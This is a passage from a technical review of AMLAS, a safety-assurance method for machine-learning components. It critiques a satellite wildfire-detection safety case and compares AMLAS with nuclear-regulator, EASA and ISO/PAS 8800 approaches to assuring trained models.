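The hazard analysis identified two hazards: the fire service misses an emergency, or it goes to a false one. The team translated the system requirements as follows:

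| Hazard | System safety requirement | ML safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | Locate a fire to within 200 metres | MLSR1: The marked area extends less than 6 pixels beyond the real fire |
| Missed emergency | Inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting | None |
| Missed emergency | Identify 95% of the fires that the camera captures | MLSR2: Identify 95% of real fires that meet an accepted threshold for satellite data |
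| False emergency | Give no more false alerts than FIRMS, which averages 52 a month | MLSR3: Report a fire in a frame without one no more than 52 times a month |
| Both | – | MLSR4: Meet these limits across the listed land types, fire sizes, cloud levels, times of day and seasons |

A false alert can send crews away from a real fire. If false alerts are frequent, operators may ignore the real ones or switch the system off. Comparing the new system with an existing service is a reasonable way to set a limit, but the figure of 52 is the FIRMS average for the whole United States. Oregon makes up less than 3% of the country's area, so its share by area would be one or two false alerts a month. Even with a tenth of the country's fires, its share would be only about five.

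The translation into MLSR3 weakens the limit further, because it applies to the number of frames that contain no real fire rather than the number of false fires. A frame with one real fire and 20 false ones would not count. A satellite crosses Oregon in about 70 seconds and takes 13 or 14 frames, so three passes could not break MLSR3 even if every frame contained a hundred false fires.

### Training on another satellite's pictures

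No pictures from the CubeSats' own cameras were available, so the developers trained the network on 2018 pictures of South America from Landsat 8, a larger satellite. The data requirements call for some pictures without wildfires, whereas those in the stop-sign example don't call for pictures without stop signs.

The labels came from rules that use seven bands of the satellite's data. Hawkins and colleagues warn that these rules may label intense heat in towns as fire. The team compared some of the labels with visible-light pictures, found a small level of error and accepted it as normal for a large data set. That is a weak reason, because such errors could train the network to give false alerts in towns.

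Pixel size is another problem. A Landsat pixel is 30 metres across, while the CubeSats' camera can resolve details as small as 10 metres. A fire 60 metres square would cover four pixels in a Landsat training image and 36 at the camera's finest resolution. Engineers could reduce the resolution of the CubeSat images to match, but the safety case does not describe this step.

The published figures are also inconsistent about how much ground a frame covers. At 30 metres per pixel, a frame would cover 63 by 47 kilometres, but the stated footprint is 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres. If the stated footprint is right, there are gaps in coverage, because the satellite moves 35.7 kilometres between frames. Fires in those gaps would not count as misses, because the 95% requirement applies only to fires that the camera captures.

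### No false positives in 1,000 tiles

The developers chose U-Net, a network that classifies every pixel, and used three of the ten available bands. Their first version took tiles of 128 by 128 pixels and missed large areas of fire. They thought the training images contained too few fires cut off at the edge of a tile, so they split the images into smaller tiles and shrank the network to match.

On 1,000 internal test tiles, the developers counted eight missed fires and no false positives. They counted a false positive only if the intersection over union for the "no fire" pixels fell below 0.99. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so the network could mark 23 pixels of an empty tile (about two hectares) as fire and still score 0.99002. That would not count as an error, even though the system should detect fires as small as one pixel.

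The sample is also too small for this requirement. If no tile in a random sample of 1,000 produces a false fire, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3% per tile. A full frame contains about 1,450 tiles, so a rate just under 0.3% would produce an average of about four false fires per frame, and the satellite would reach 52 in about a minute.

The eight missed fires are hard to interpret too. The team divided eight by all 1,000 tiles and reported that the network found 99.2% of fires. The miss rate should use only the tiles that contained fires, but the paper does not give the number of those tiles. If fewer than 160 tiles contained fires, the network missed more than 5% of them and failed MLSR2.

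### Failure in towns

People from another organisation collected the verification pictures and did not tell the developers which ones contained fires. They chose places to represent each type of land, such as New Zealand for temperate rainforest and Greater Tokyo for towns, and varied the size of the fire and the amount of cloud. These pictures also came from Landsat 8, so they tested the network in new places but not with a new camera.

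None of the urban pictures met the requirements, and all produced many false detections. This is the most useful result in the safety case, because a single score for all types of land could have hidden it. The faulty urban labels may be the cause, though Hawkins and colleagues do not make that connection.

They conclude that the network is unsuitable for towns and that the safety case should record this as a limit on its use. The satellites will still pass over towns, so the system would need a map that blocks alerts there, and the fire service would need to know that it will receive no warnings for those areas. Someone would also have to decide where the blocked area ends, because a fire at the edge of a town is especially dangerous to people. The published case does not address any of this.

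One other picture failed because the marked area did not line up with the fire, and the team had not found the reason.

The verification pictures also left a gap in fire size. They showed fires smaller than 30 metres, which MLSR4 excludes, and larger than 100 metres, but none between 30 and 90 metres, where MLSR4 includes two classes of fire. The safety consultancy Adelard explains in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) that testing only the extremes is risky for a trained model because it may fail far from any expected boundary. Engineers can test conventional software this way because they understand how it behaves between the extremes.

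### A simulated pass over Oregon

Engineers cannot drive a satellite round a test track before they rely on it. The network had not yet flown, so the team connected real hardware to a simulation and gave it Landsat pictures of Oregon. The team had hoped to compare the results with FIRMS, but the NASA satellites had passed over at a different time. Instead, team members looked at the infrared pictures, in which active fire appears bright blue, and judged the unclear cases in three ways:

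| Standard for unclear cases | Missed fires | False fires |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The network made 921 detections in the pass, so it found more than 99% of the fires even by the critical standard. The false alerts are much more worrying. Hawkins and colleagues say the network "marginally missed" the limit by the critical standard and met it by the other two. But the limit is 52 a month, and the 96 false alerts by the critical standard came from one pass. By the moderate standard, a second similar pass in the same month would bring the total to 54, which is also over the limit. About 1% of FIRMS detections are false, compared with 2.9% of the network's by the moderate standard and 10.4% by the critical one.

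The evidence therefore supports the claim about false alerts only if the generous standard is correct. To check this, the team would need ground records of where fires were burning when the satellite took the pictures.

The fire service can check an alert against other sources, such as people on the ground, and can consider the number of fires and their distance. This is a safeguard for a single alert, but checking 921 detections from one pass would be much harder. Once the satellites are in orbit, engineers plan to compare alerts with other fire data and update the software if necessary, but these checks will come too late to stop a crew that has already left in response to a false alert.

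### Claims without a published argument

Paterson and colleagues describe the wildfire case as a full application of AMLAS, but the case includes argument diagrams for only the first five stages. For deployment, it has test results but no completed argument. It has no log of the errors the network is likely to make and no claim that the rest of the system can tolerate them, although the 2021 guidance calls for both. The team planned to develop this part as the system came closer to launch, and to study how updates affect the safety case.

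The assumption that the system requirements are correct also has no published support, because the safety case for the whole system is separate. This gap matters most for the three-hour limit, which the team did not allocate to the network because it depends mainly on how often the satellites return. If the eight satellites only look straight down, together they would photograph a given place in Oregon in daylight about once or twice a week. They can turn towards chosen targets, but someone would have to know where to point them. The network is also not meant to work at night, so the system could not meet the limit for a fire that starts soon after dark.

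MLSR1 allows the network a location error of up to 180 of the permitted 200 metres, which leaves 20 metres for errors in the rest of the system. From an altitude of 450 kilometres, an error of 0.003 degrees in the camera's direction would exceed that margin, shifting the reported position by about 24 metres.

### Luffy AI, robotics and defence

There is much less public evidence about other industrial uses. Luffy AI, which develops neural network controllers, reportedly uses AMLAS, but there seems to be no published safety case or evaluation of its controllers. Without one, people outside the company can't judge whether AMLAS improved the controllers.

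Researchers at York are at an earlier stage with a robot arm for nuclear gloveboxes. They are trying AMLAS on it but do not seem to have published a completed safety case.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has published a short guide for the people it works with, *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, which introduces how to judge and describe the trustworthiness of these systems. Paterson and colleagues list it as guidance that AMLAS supported. This is evidence of AMLAS's influence, but the guide is neither a safety case for a military system nor an evaluation of AMLAS.

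### AMLAS and the nuclear regulator

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, has examined AI in more detail. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) summarizes a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies discussed possible uses of AI before anyone sought permission for them. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy was a partner. The two proposed uses were looking for defects in X-ray images of welds, and sorting and measuring nuclear waste. Both involve offline supervised learning, the main focus of AMLAS.

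The project included an event about AMLAS. ONR's report describes AMLAS as an established framework from the car industry in one place and as an approach from medicine in another, but York wrote it for use in any industry. In the report, which is not a formal regulatory position, ONR treats AMLAS as a source of lessons and does not require or recommend it for nuclear sites. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own framework for evidence, in proportion to the system's role and risk.

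The participants discussed mock safety cases with three main claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and the system will meet them in the future. AMLAS addresses similar claims but puts much less emphasis on the third. ONR found no fundamental reason why the two uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it left open whether a finished system could meet the safety requirements. One difficulty is that careful manufacturing leaves few defective welds to train or test a model on.

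Adelard's 2026 report for ONR does not include AMLAS in its bibliography or its appendix on standards. The report concludes that developers cannot currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional technology. A safety case must therefore show that the system can tolerate the component's failures, or detect them and recover. A nuclear company using the 2025 version of AMLAS would have to add those claims to the deployment argument.

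Adelard and ONR also differ in emphasis on updates. Adelard expects that any change to the training data or process will probably require complete revalidation, because even the order of the data can affect the result. ONR wants companies to assess the effect of each change first, since not every change needs complete revalidation. If a company retrained its weld inspection model with ten new pictures of a rare defect, Adelard's approach would probably mean repeating all the tests. Under ONR's approach, the company could repeat fewer if it showed that the model's behaviour on other welds had not changed, but showing this would itself require tests on those welds.

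## How AMLAS relates to EASA learning assurance for aviation

ONR expects each nuclear use of AI to need its own evidence framework. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, is instead writing a common framework for civil aviation. The part on trained models is called learning assurance.

Aircraft engineers follow a process called development assurance, in which they write requirements, trace each one to the design and code, and test the result. They cannot trace a requirement to individual weights in a neural network, so learning assurance is the planned, systematic work a team does to show, with enough confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must meet its requirements, generalise to new data and be robust.

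EASA developed the process in two projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight control software. The first ended in 2020 and used a system that guides landings by camera. EASA (2021) describes a W-shaped development process as that project's essential finding. The second ended in 2021 and used a system that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports how the second project examined the move from the developers' machines to the computer on board.

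In March 2024, EASA turned this work into a list of objectives in its *Concept Paper Issue 02*. The paper is not yet definitive guidance, but EASA can apply it to individual certification projects.

### Levels of authority and criticality

EASA classifies an application by how much authority the system has. Pai's camera system, which warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign, would be Level 1, because the pilot decides what to do and does it. It would be Level 2 if it braked by itself while the pilot watched and could overrule it. Level 3 systems have full authority and are supervised remotely or not at all. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

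Criticality is a separate scale that measures how bad a failure would be. For aircraft equipment it runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in components that contain no A or B items. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, nothing more critical than D is allowed. A failed No Entry warning counts as minor, which normally means D, so Pai's system would qualify.

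AMLAS sets no such limit. Nothing in the method prevents a team from completing all six stages for a component whose failure would destroy the aircraft. EASA's limit is crude, but it reflects the fact that nobody yet knows how to produce strong enough evidence for the most critical uses.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. The W has a second dip because the team builds the model twice, first by training it and then by converting it into software that can run on the aircraft.

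1. **Requirements.** The team collects the safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements on the component. It also defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions the component must handle, including properties of the sensor such as camera blur from vibration.
2. **Data management.** The team collects, labels and prepares the data, then divides them into training, validation and test sets. It checks the data against quality requirements at each step.
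3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the team chooses the type of model, the training algorithm, the measures of performance and the acceptable results. If it wants to rely on the training software as evidence, it must qualify that software.
4. **Training.** Developers train models and compare them on the validation set.
5. **Learning process verification.** The team evaluates the chosen model on the test set. It also checks whether small changes in the training data or the random starting weights alter the outcome, and how the model handles sensor noise, bad weather, unfamiliar inputs and deliberately misleading ones.
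6. **Implementation.** Engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer, perhaps compressing it on the way.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They verify the converted model, which EASA calls the inference model, for accuracy, running time and use of memory.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** A final check confirms that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.
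9. **Requirements verification.** The team returns to conventional methods and tests the component and the system against their requirements.

The most ambitious objective concerns generalisation. The applicant must provide a numerical bound on the gap between a model's error in development and its error in service. One of the formulas EASA gives is

*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*],

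where *G* is the gap, *n* is the number of training examples and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, *d*, measures the complexity of a family of models. It is the largest number of examples to which the family can fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels.

For a family with a VC dimension of one million, which is low for a modern image network, keeping *G* below one percentage point would take about 124 billion training pictures. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks. It points to bounds based on test data instead, which do not depend on the model's complexity. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

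*P*(|measured error − true error| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nε*²),

where *n* is now the number of independent test pictures. For a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of being wrong, the team needs about 18,400. The pictures must be a random sample of what the camera will see in service, and the developers must not have used them to choose the model.

AMLAS has no equivalent objective.

### Matching the steps to AMLAS

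The matches below are an interpretation of the two methods, not an official mapping by EASA or York.

| EASA | Nearest part of AMLAS | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Stages 1 and 2 | Partial | EASA adds security, monitoring and data recording; AMLAS adds an explicit claim that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation |
| Data management | Stage 3 | Close | EASA adds protection against corruption and checks the distribution of the data |
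| Learning process management and training | Stage 4 | Close | EASA adds bounds on generalisation and, in some cases, qualified training software |
| Learning process verification | Stage 4 internal tests; Stage 5 | Partial | EASA adds the stability of the training algorithm; AMLAS adds data hidden from the developers |
| Implementation | Stage 6 | Partial | EASA requires set tolerances for changes in the model's outputs |
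| Inference model verification and integration | Stage 6 | Close to the 2025 version | EASA treats the converted model as a separate item to verify |
| Independent data and learning verification | Stage 3 checks; Stage 5 independence | Partial | AMLAS has no final audit of how the team used its data |
| Requirements verification | Stage 6 | Close | AMLAS covers the component, while EASA's process continues up to the system |
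| Explainability, human factors and ethics | Only where they affect safety | Gap in AMLAS | EASA sets separate objectives |
| No argument patterns | A pattern for every stage | Gap in EASA | AMLAS requires reasoning that connects the evidence |

The final audit could catch a mistake that AMLAS might miss. For example, developers might retrain a model four times and, on the third attempt, copy a folder of test pictures into the training set. The AMLAS Stage 3 checks would already have passed, because the data sets were separate when the team checked them.

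The names of the data sets are likely to cause confusion. EASA's training and validation sets both belong to what AMLAS calls development data. EASA's test set is closest to the AMLAS verification data, although EASA describes the set's independence mainly as sharing no data points with the other two sets, rather than as being kept from the developers. However, EASA warns more clearly than AMLAS that changing the model after a poor test result may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

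The component's boundary may also differ between AMLAS and EASA's guidance. EASA's "AI/ML constituent" includes the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. In the stop-sign example, the filter that discards brief false detections comes after the detector. If an aviation team put that filter inside the constituent, a requirement for "the component" would apply to the filtered results, and tests on single frames would no longer show that the component met it.

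### What a mapping can establish

An existing mapping of AMLAS onto another set of objectives shows how useful such a table is. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, sets objectives at three levels in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B; SCSC, 2022): the computation that turns an input into an output, the architecture around it, and the whole platform, such as a car. An appendix compares these objectives with AMLAS in what SCSC calls a "top-level" mapping.

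SCSC compared its objectives with other documents partly to check that the objectives were valid. Mapping them to AMLAS reveals topics that one document covers and the other omits. A company that has followed one document can also use the mapping to find the relevant parts of the other.

The same evidence may not satisfy both documents, even where their headings match. AMLAS and SCSC both use "verification data" for data that people independent of the developers use for assurance, but SCSC allows these data to overlap with the training and test data. A team could therefore follow SCSC's definition and break the AMLAS rule that verification inputs must play no part in development.

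Mappings also go out of date, and SCSC published this one in January 2022, three years before York revised the deployment stage. One of SCSC's objectives is that the system tolerates operational inputs that are inconsistent with the training inputs. The 2025 deployment pattern no longer includes the 2021 pattern's claims about tolerating the model's errors, so any match that relied on those claims needs rechecking.

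A mapping also cannot show that either document makes a system safer. SCSC says its objectives are not yet "proven through use", and agreement with another untested list would not prove them.

### Complying with objectives and defending an argument

An applicant to EASA shows how it has met each objective, using methods that EASA accepts, while a team using AMLAS argues that the component meets its safety requirements. Each approach exposes mistakes that the other can miss.

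The stop-sign detector met MLR1, its target for average precision, but found too few signs to meet SR1. Under EASA's approach, the team would capture MLR1, have experts review it, train the model and record that it passed, with a document for each objective. A good reviewer could find the error, because EASA requires the applicant to validate its requirements and to report test performance back to the safety assessment. In an AMLAS argument, however, the team has to state as a separate claim that MLR1 is a valid translation of SR1, so a reviewer can see exactly which claim is false.

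A list of objectives like EASA's is better at preventing omissions. The AMLAS learning pattern includes a broad claim that the development process was appropriate. A team could support that claim with a well-kept log and never check whether retraining from different random initial weights produces a much worse detector. An applicant to EASA would have to analyse this or explain why they had not.

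Both approaches require judgement. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA does not specify the tools and processes for achieving its objectives, and how to achieve them is an open question. Under AMLAS, the team must likewise decide how much data is enough.

The practical difference is that EASA can refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas an AMLAS team may have no outside reviewer. A certification authority would probably have asked the SMIRK team why its limit for repeated misses differed between its requirements and its results.

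An aviation company could use the AMLAS patterns to explain why its evidence is sufficient, then cite the same documents as evidence for EASA's objectives. It would still have to meet every applicable objective, however persuasive its argument.

### Verifying the model that will run

EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model more sharply than AMLAS does. It requires engineers to identify every change they make after training and assess its effect. They also set a tolerance for the difference between the two models' outputs before comparing them.

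This would help with the quantised stop-sign detector from Stage 6, which lost some signs when its confidence scores all fell by 0.03. The comparison would fail with a tolerance of 0.01 but pass with a tolerance of 0.05, even though the car would still miss those signs. The team therefore has to derive the tolerance from the confidence threshold at which the car acts, instead of choosing a number that looks small.

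The repeated verification in the 2025 version of AMLAS would also expose the problem if the detector lost enough signs to fall below SR1. If it lost fewer, it would pass, and AMLAS would not require anyone to explain the drop. EASA's comparison could still reveal that the conversion had changed the model in an unintended way.

EASA uses the same test set for both models, so any difference in the results comes from the conversion or the new platform. The second test is not an independent measurement, because if the test pictures were unusually easy, both models would score too high.

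The approval also depends on the platform. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that if the hardware or software on which the model runs changes, the company must analyze which objectives it has to reassess. AMLAS has no comparable rule for the work before Stage 6.

### Explainability, human factors and ethics

EASA wants two kinds of explanation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about how the model produced its results, while pilots and controllers need explanations they can understand and use in time. For the No Entry warning, an investigator might want the stored frames and the model's scores, but the pilot might need only an alert and the sign's position. EASA also requires the system to record data for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

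Under AMLAS, a team would add a requirement for explanations only if the hazard analysis showed that a confusing alert could lead to harm.

The ethics objectives are further from AMLAS. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists their subjects, including personal data, unfair bias, environmental impact, people's attachment to the system and the loss of human skills. Most of these are outside AMLAS's scope unless they affect safety. Some are also partly outside EASA's remit, and EASA leaves the assessment of effects on jobs and society to other authorities.

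Loss of skill shows why the boundary is hard to draw. If pilots get used to the No Entry warnings and stop looking for signs, a failed warning becomes more dangerous. Pai's severity rating might then be wrong, and the requirement that the model detect the sign in 90% of frames might be wrong too, because it depends on that rating. EASA requires applicants to assess this risk and address it through pilot training. The risk would matter just as much under AMLAS, but the team would depend on someone raising it in the hazard analysis before Stage 1.

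### Data completeness under both methods

Suppose the No Entry team describes its operating conditions with five features: four ranges of visibility, three of light, three of rain, four of distance and two conditions of the sign. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 combinations. The team has pictures of 260 of them, or about 90%.

Under AMLAS, the team reports this count in its data validation results, [S], and cites them to support the completeness claim, G3.5. It also has to justify the 28 gaps. EASA suggests almost the same calculation, which divides the range of possible inputs into boxes, one for each combination, and counts the data points in each.

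EASA's operational design domain should also include relevant camera properties. If the team adds three levels of blur from vibration, the number of combinations rises to 864. The same pictures might cover only 410 of these, so coverage would fall from 90% to 47%.

EASA looks for completeness in all three data sets, whereas Paterson and colleagues do not require it for verification data. The team would therefore have to repeat the count for each set, because a total for all the pictures could fail to show that the test set had none taken at night.

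EASA also wants each data set to be representative, meaning sampled independently and from the right distribution. As in Stage 3, this can conflict with completeness. If fog occurs in 2% of taxi operations, a representative set of 1,000 pictures should contain about 20 foggy ones. If the team makes 200 of the 1,000 foggy to fill the empty boxes, a chi-square test, which measures how far counts depart from those expected, gives about 1,653, and any value above 3.84 fails at the usual 5% level.

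The remedy from Stage 5, a random sample kept apart from the difficult cases, would work here too. The team could reuse much of its AMLAS evidence:

| AMLAS evidence | Use under EASA's objectives | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| Data requirements [L] | Data quality requirements | Add traceability and protection against corruption |
| Data generation log [Q] | Tracing the data to their source | Show that others can reproduce each operation |
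| Coverage counts in [S] | Data completeness | Add camera properties and count each data set separately |
| Reasons for gaps in [S] | Expert judgement on completeness | Obtain EASA's agreement |
| Difficult cases in the verification data [P] | Robustness tests | Do not use them to estimate ordinary error rates |
| None required | Data representativeness | Compare the data with the expected distribution |

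The coverage count is the easiest item to reuse, but it does not determine how many pictures each box needs. EASA drew on MLEAP, a two-year research project on ways to meet EASA's objectives. It lists the participants as Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA's concept paper concludes from the project's results that teams must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, usually, extensive expert judgement.

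### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA has begun to turn the concept papers into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). The proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them.

The consultation closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. It was planned for 2026, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), but had not been published at the time of AVweb's report.

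In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules or knowledge). Comments closed on 12 August. The new reinforcement learning material would be the natural comparison for AMLAS-RL. Issue 02 rules out systems that continue to learn in service, a limit it shares with AMLAS.

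Companies also need an industry standard that sets out how to do the work. EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, and the American engineering body SAE are jointly preparing one, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, for developing and assuring aviation systems that use machine learning. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date.

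In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with its target date pushed back to 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and a report on reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

Until the standard and the rules are final, companies have to agree with the regulator on the evidence for each project. The US Federal Aviation Administration has chosen to learn from such projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The companies and the regulator could settle the method without much risk because the pilot makes the decision and the function is at criticality level D. An AMLAS safety case could support a similar discussion with EASA, but it would not by itself entitle a company to approval.

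## How AMLAS relates to ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, is the car industry's counterpart to EASA's work. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. The document applies to safety-related systems that use AI in any series-produced road vehicle except mopeds. It focuses on machine learning but is not limited to particular methods.

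PAS stands for publicly available specification. ISO publishes one when an industry needs guidance quickly, and a PAS requires less agreement than a full International Standard. After at most six years, ISO has to convert it into an International Standard or withdraw it. A PAS has no legal force of its own. ISO/PAS 8800 is 172 pages long and costs 227 Swiss francs, although the introduction and list of contents are free.

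### How it works with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Carmakers use ISO/PAS 8800 with the two standards the SMIRK team encountered. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers systems that are unsafe even when they work as designed. Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, says in summary that ISO/PAS 8800 adds the question of whether people can trust the AI system's decisions.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to trained models. Mickle and Nelson, in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, quote its definition of AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in specification or performance, such as too few foggy images in the training data. Safety here means freedom from physical injury and damage to health, so the definition doesn't cover ethics.

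Some systems need only two of the three documents. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. That software doesn't need ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. The stop-sign detector would need all three documents, but the filter that discards its brief false detections contains no trained model, so engineers would develop the filter without ISO/PAS 8800.

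Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to others. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper argues that existing standards do not do this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but may prompt the driver to take over. The objection applies equally to AMLAS, which assumes that the allocated requirements are correct (assumption A1.1).

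### Clauses 7 to 15 and the AMLAS stages

The requirements are in nine clauses. The table matches them to AMLAS, based on the specification's public parts and papers about it. The matches are an interpretation, and neither ISO nor York seems to have published an official mapping.

| Clause | Nearest part of AMLAS | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 7. AI safety management | The order of the six stages and the returns to earlier ones | AMLAS has no stage for managing an organisation's safety work |
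| 8. Assurance arguments | All six argument patterns | AMLAS builds a pattern into every stage; the specification has an optional example |
| 9. AI safety requirements | Stages 1 and 2; [B], [D], [E], [H], [J] | The specification also requires a record of known insufficiencies |
| 10. Choice of technology and measures | Stage 4 and part of Stage 6; [U], [V] | The specification covers safeguards around the model, such as redundancy |
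| 11. Data | Stage 3; [L] to [S] | The specification adds a safety analysis of the data and their maintenance |
| 12. Verification and validation | Stages 5 and 6; [Z] and the integration test results | The specification gives rules for deriving test cases |
| 13. Safety analysis | Part of Stage 2; the 2021 error log, [DD] | AMLAS has no separate activity for this |
| 14. Operation | Stage 6 | The specification covers field data, retraining and periodic review of the argument |
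| 15. Tools | Tool choices in [U]; software libraries in the 2025 assumptions log, [DD] | AMLAS has no claim that the tools are trustworthy |

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 draws safety requirements from more sources than AMLAS does. AMLAS derives its ML safety requirements mainly from the system safety requirements allocated to the ML component. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends, which also include safety analyses, general safety properties and weaknesses that emerge in operation. Mickle and Nelson reproduce a table of 12 such properties, including robustness, explainability, fairness and maintainability. AMLAS leaves teams to add the last three when they matter for safety.

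Mickle and Nelson also give an example of how a requirement changes under Clause 9. At first, the probability of failing to detect a nearby pedestrian twice in a row must be below one in a million per hour. That probability may be impossible to calculate for a neural network because the range of possible inputs is too complex. The team therefore replaces the requirement with a limit it can test over a set number of driving hours, and must also show that the test included varied pedestrians.

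Limiting consecutive misses is better than SR1's requirement of 95% of frames, which could be met despite a long run of misses. But to support a rate below one in a million per hour at 95% confidence by testing alone, the team would need about three million hours of driving without a double miss, or 342 years of nonstop driving for one car.

Clause 12 requires pass and fail criteria for every test of an AI component. Teams derive the tests from a combination of established software methods, including boundary-value testing. For SR1, that might mean testing with signs at 79 and 81 metres. Adelard's warning about the wildfire network applies here, since nothing makes a trained model fail at 80 metres in particular, and it might fail at 43. Teams therefore need to test throughout the range as well as at the boundary.

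### What Clause 8 expects of an argument

ISO accepts that it cannot write detailed requirements that would make every AI system safe enough, because uses vary too much and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument. AMLAS is based on the same reasoning, so AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 are closer to each other than either is to EASA's list of objectives.

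Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the context of the argument, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and the evaluation of the finished argument. The public parts of the standard do not prescribe a notation, so a team could probably use GSN and the AMLAS patterns. The section on evaluation is an advantage because a team can fill in every AMLAS pattern with weak evidence and still have a diagram that looks complete.

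Annex B of ISO/PAS 8800 contains an example argument. Like AMLAS, ISO's August 2024 draft of that annex offers a pattern, which covers supervised machine learning. The annex is informative, so following it is optional.

The draft also shows assurance claim points attached to an assumption, a reasoning step and evidence. AMLAS mainly uses these points to connect its data and learning arguments to the contexts of a claim. If a team attached a claim point to assumption A1.1, the team would have to argue separately that the allocated requirements are correct, or at least cite the argument in the safety case for the whole car.

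AMLAS connects evidence to claims more closely than ISO/PAS 8800 does. The clauses of the specification end with lists of work products, such as a verification report. AMLAS gives each artefact a letter and a place in a particular pattern, so an engineer knows that [J] has to support the claim that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation.

### One requirement through the BSI use case

In January 2025 the British standards body, BSI, published *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example that applies the specification to a road sign detector. Hawkins was also first author of the AMLAS guidance, so the use case is not an independent comparison.

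The text never mentions AMLAS, but anyone who knows the stop-sign example will recognise it. The use case has the same three allocated requirements, two ML safety requirements and five data requirements, with small changes in wording. It also uses the same YOLO model from a truck. SR1, the requirement to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, would need the following evidence:

| Work product in ISO/PAS 8800 | Content for SR1 | AMLAS artefacts that could serve |
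|---|---|---|
| Input space definition | Roads, weather and the format of the camera's images | [B], [C], [D] |
| AI safety requirements | SR1 and its translation into MLR1 and MLR2 | [E], [H], [J] |
| Dataset requirements specification | DR1 to DR5 | [L], [M] |
| Evidence from the dataset lifecycle | The three data sets and the checks on them | [N], [O], [P], [Q], [S] |
| Evidence from the dataset safety analysis | Absent from the use case | No direct equivalent |
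| Implemented AI component and its development process | The chosen model and the reasons for choosing it | [U], [V], [X] |
| AI system verification report | Average precision on the verification data, including in fog | [Z], [AA] |
| Known insufficiencies | Haze levels above 0.5 | The 2021 error log, [DD] |
| AI system validation report | Absent from the use case | Integration test results: [FF] in 2021, [HH] in 2025 |

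The evidence does not establish SR1, because the use case stops after verifying the model against MLR1 and MLR2. A detector that finds only 90% of the signs can meet MLR1, as the counterexample in Stage 2 showed. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses this gap by requiring safety validation, which must confirm that the AI system meets its allocated requirements inside the larger system. AMLAS Stage 6 serves the same purpose, and both would catch the bad translation of SR1 into MLR1 and MLR2 late in development.

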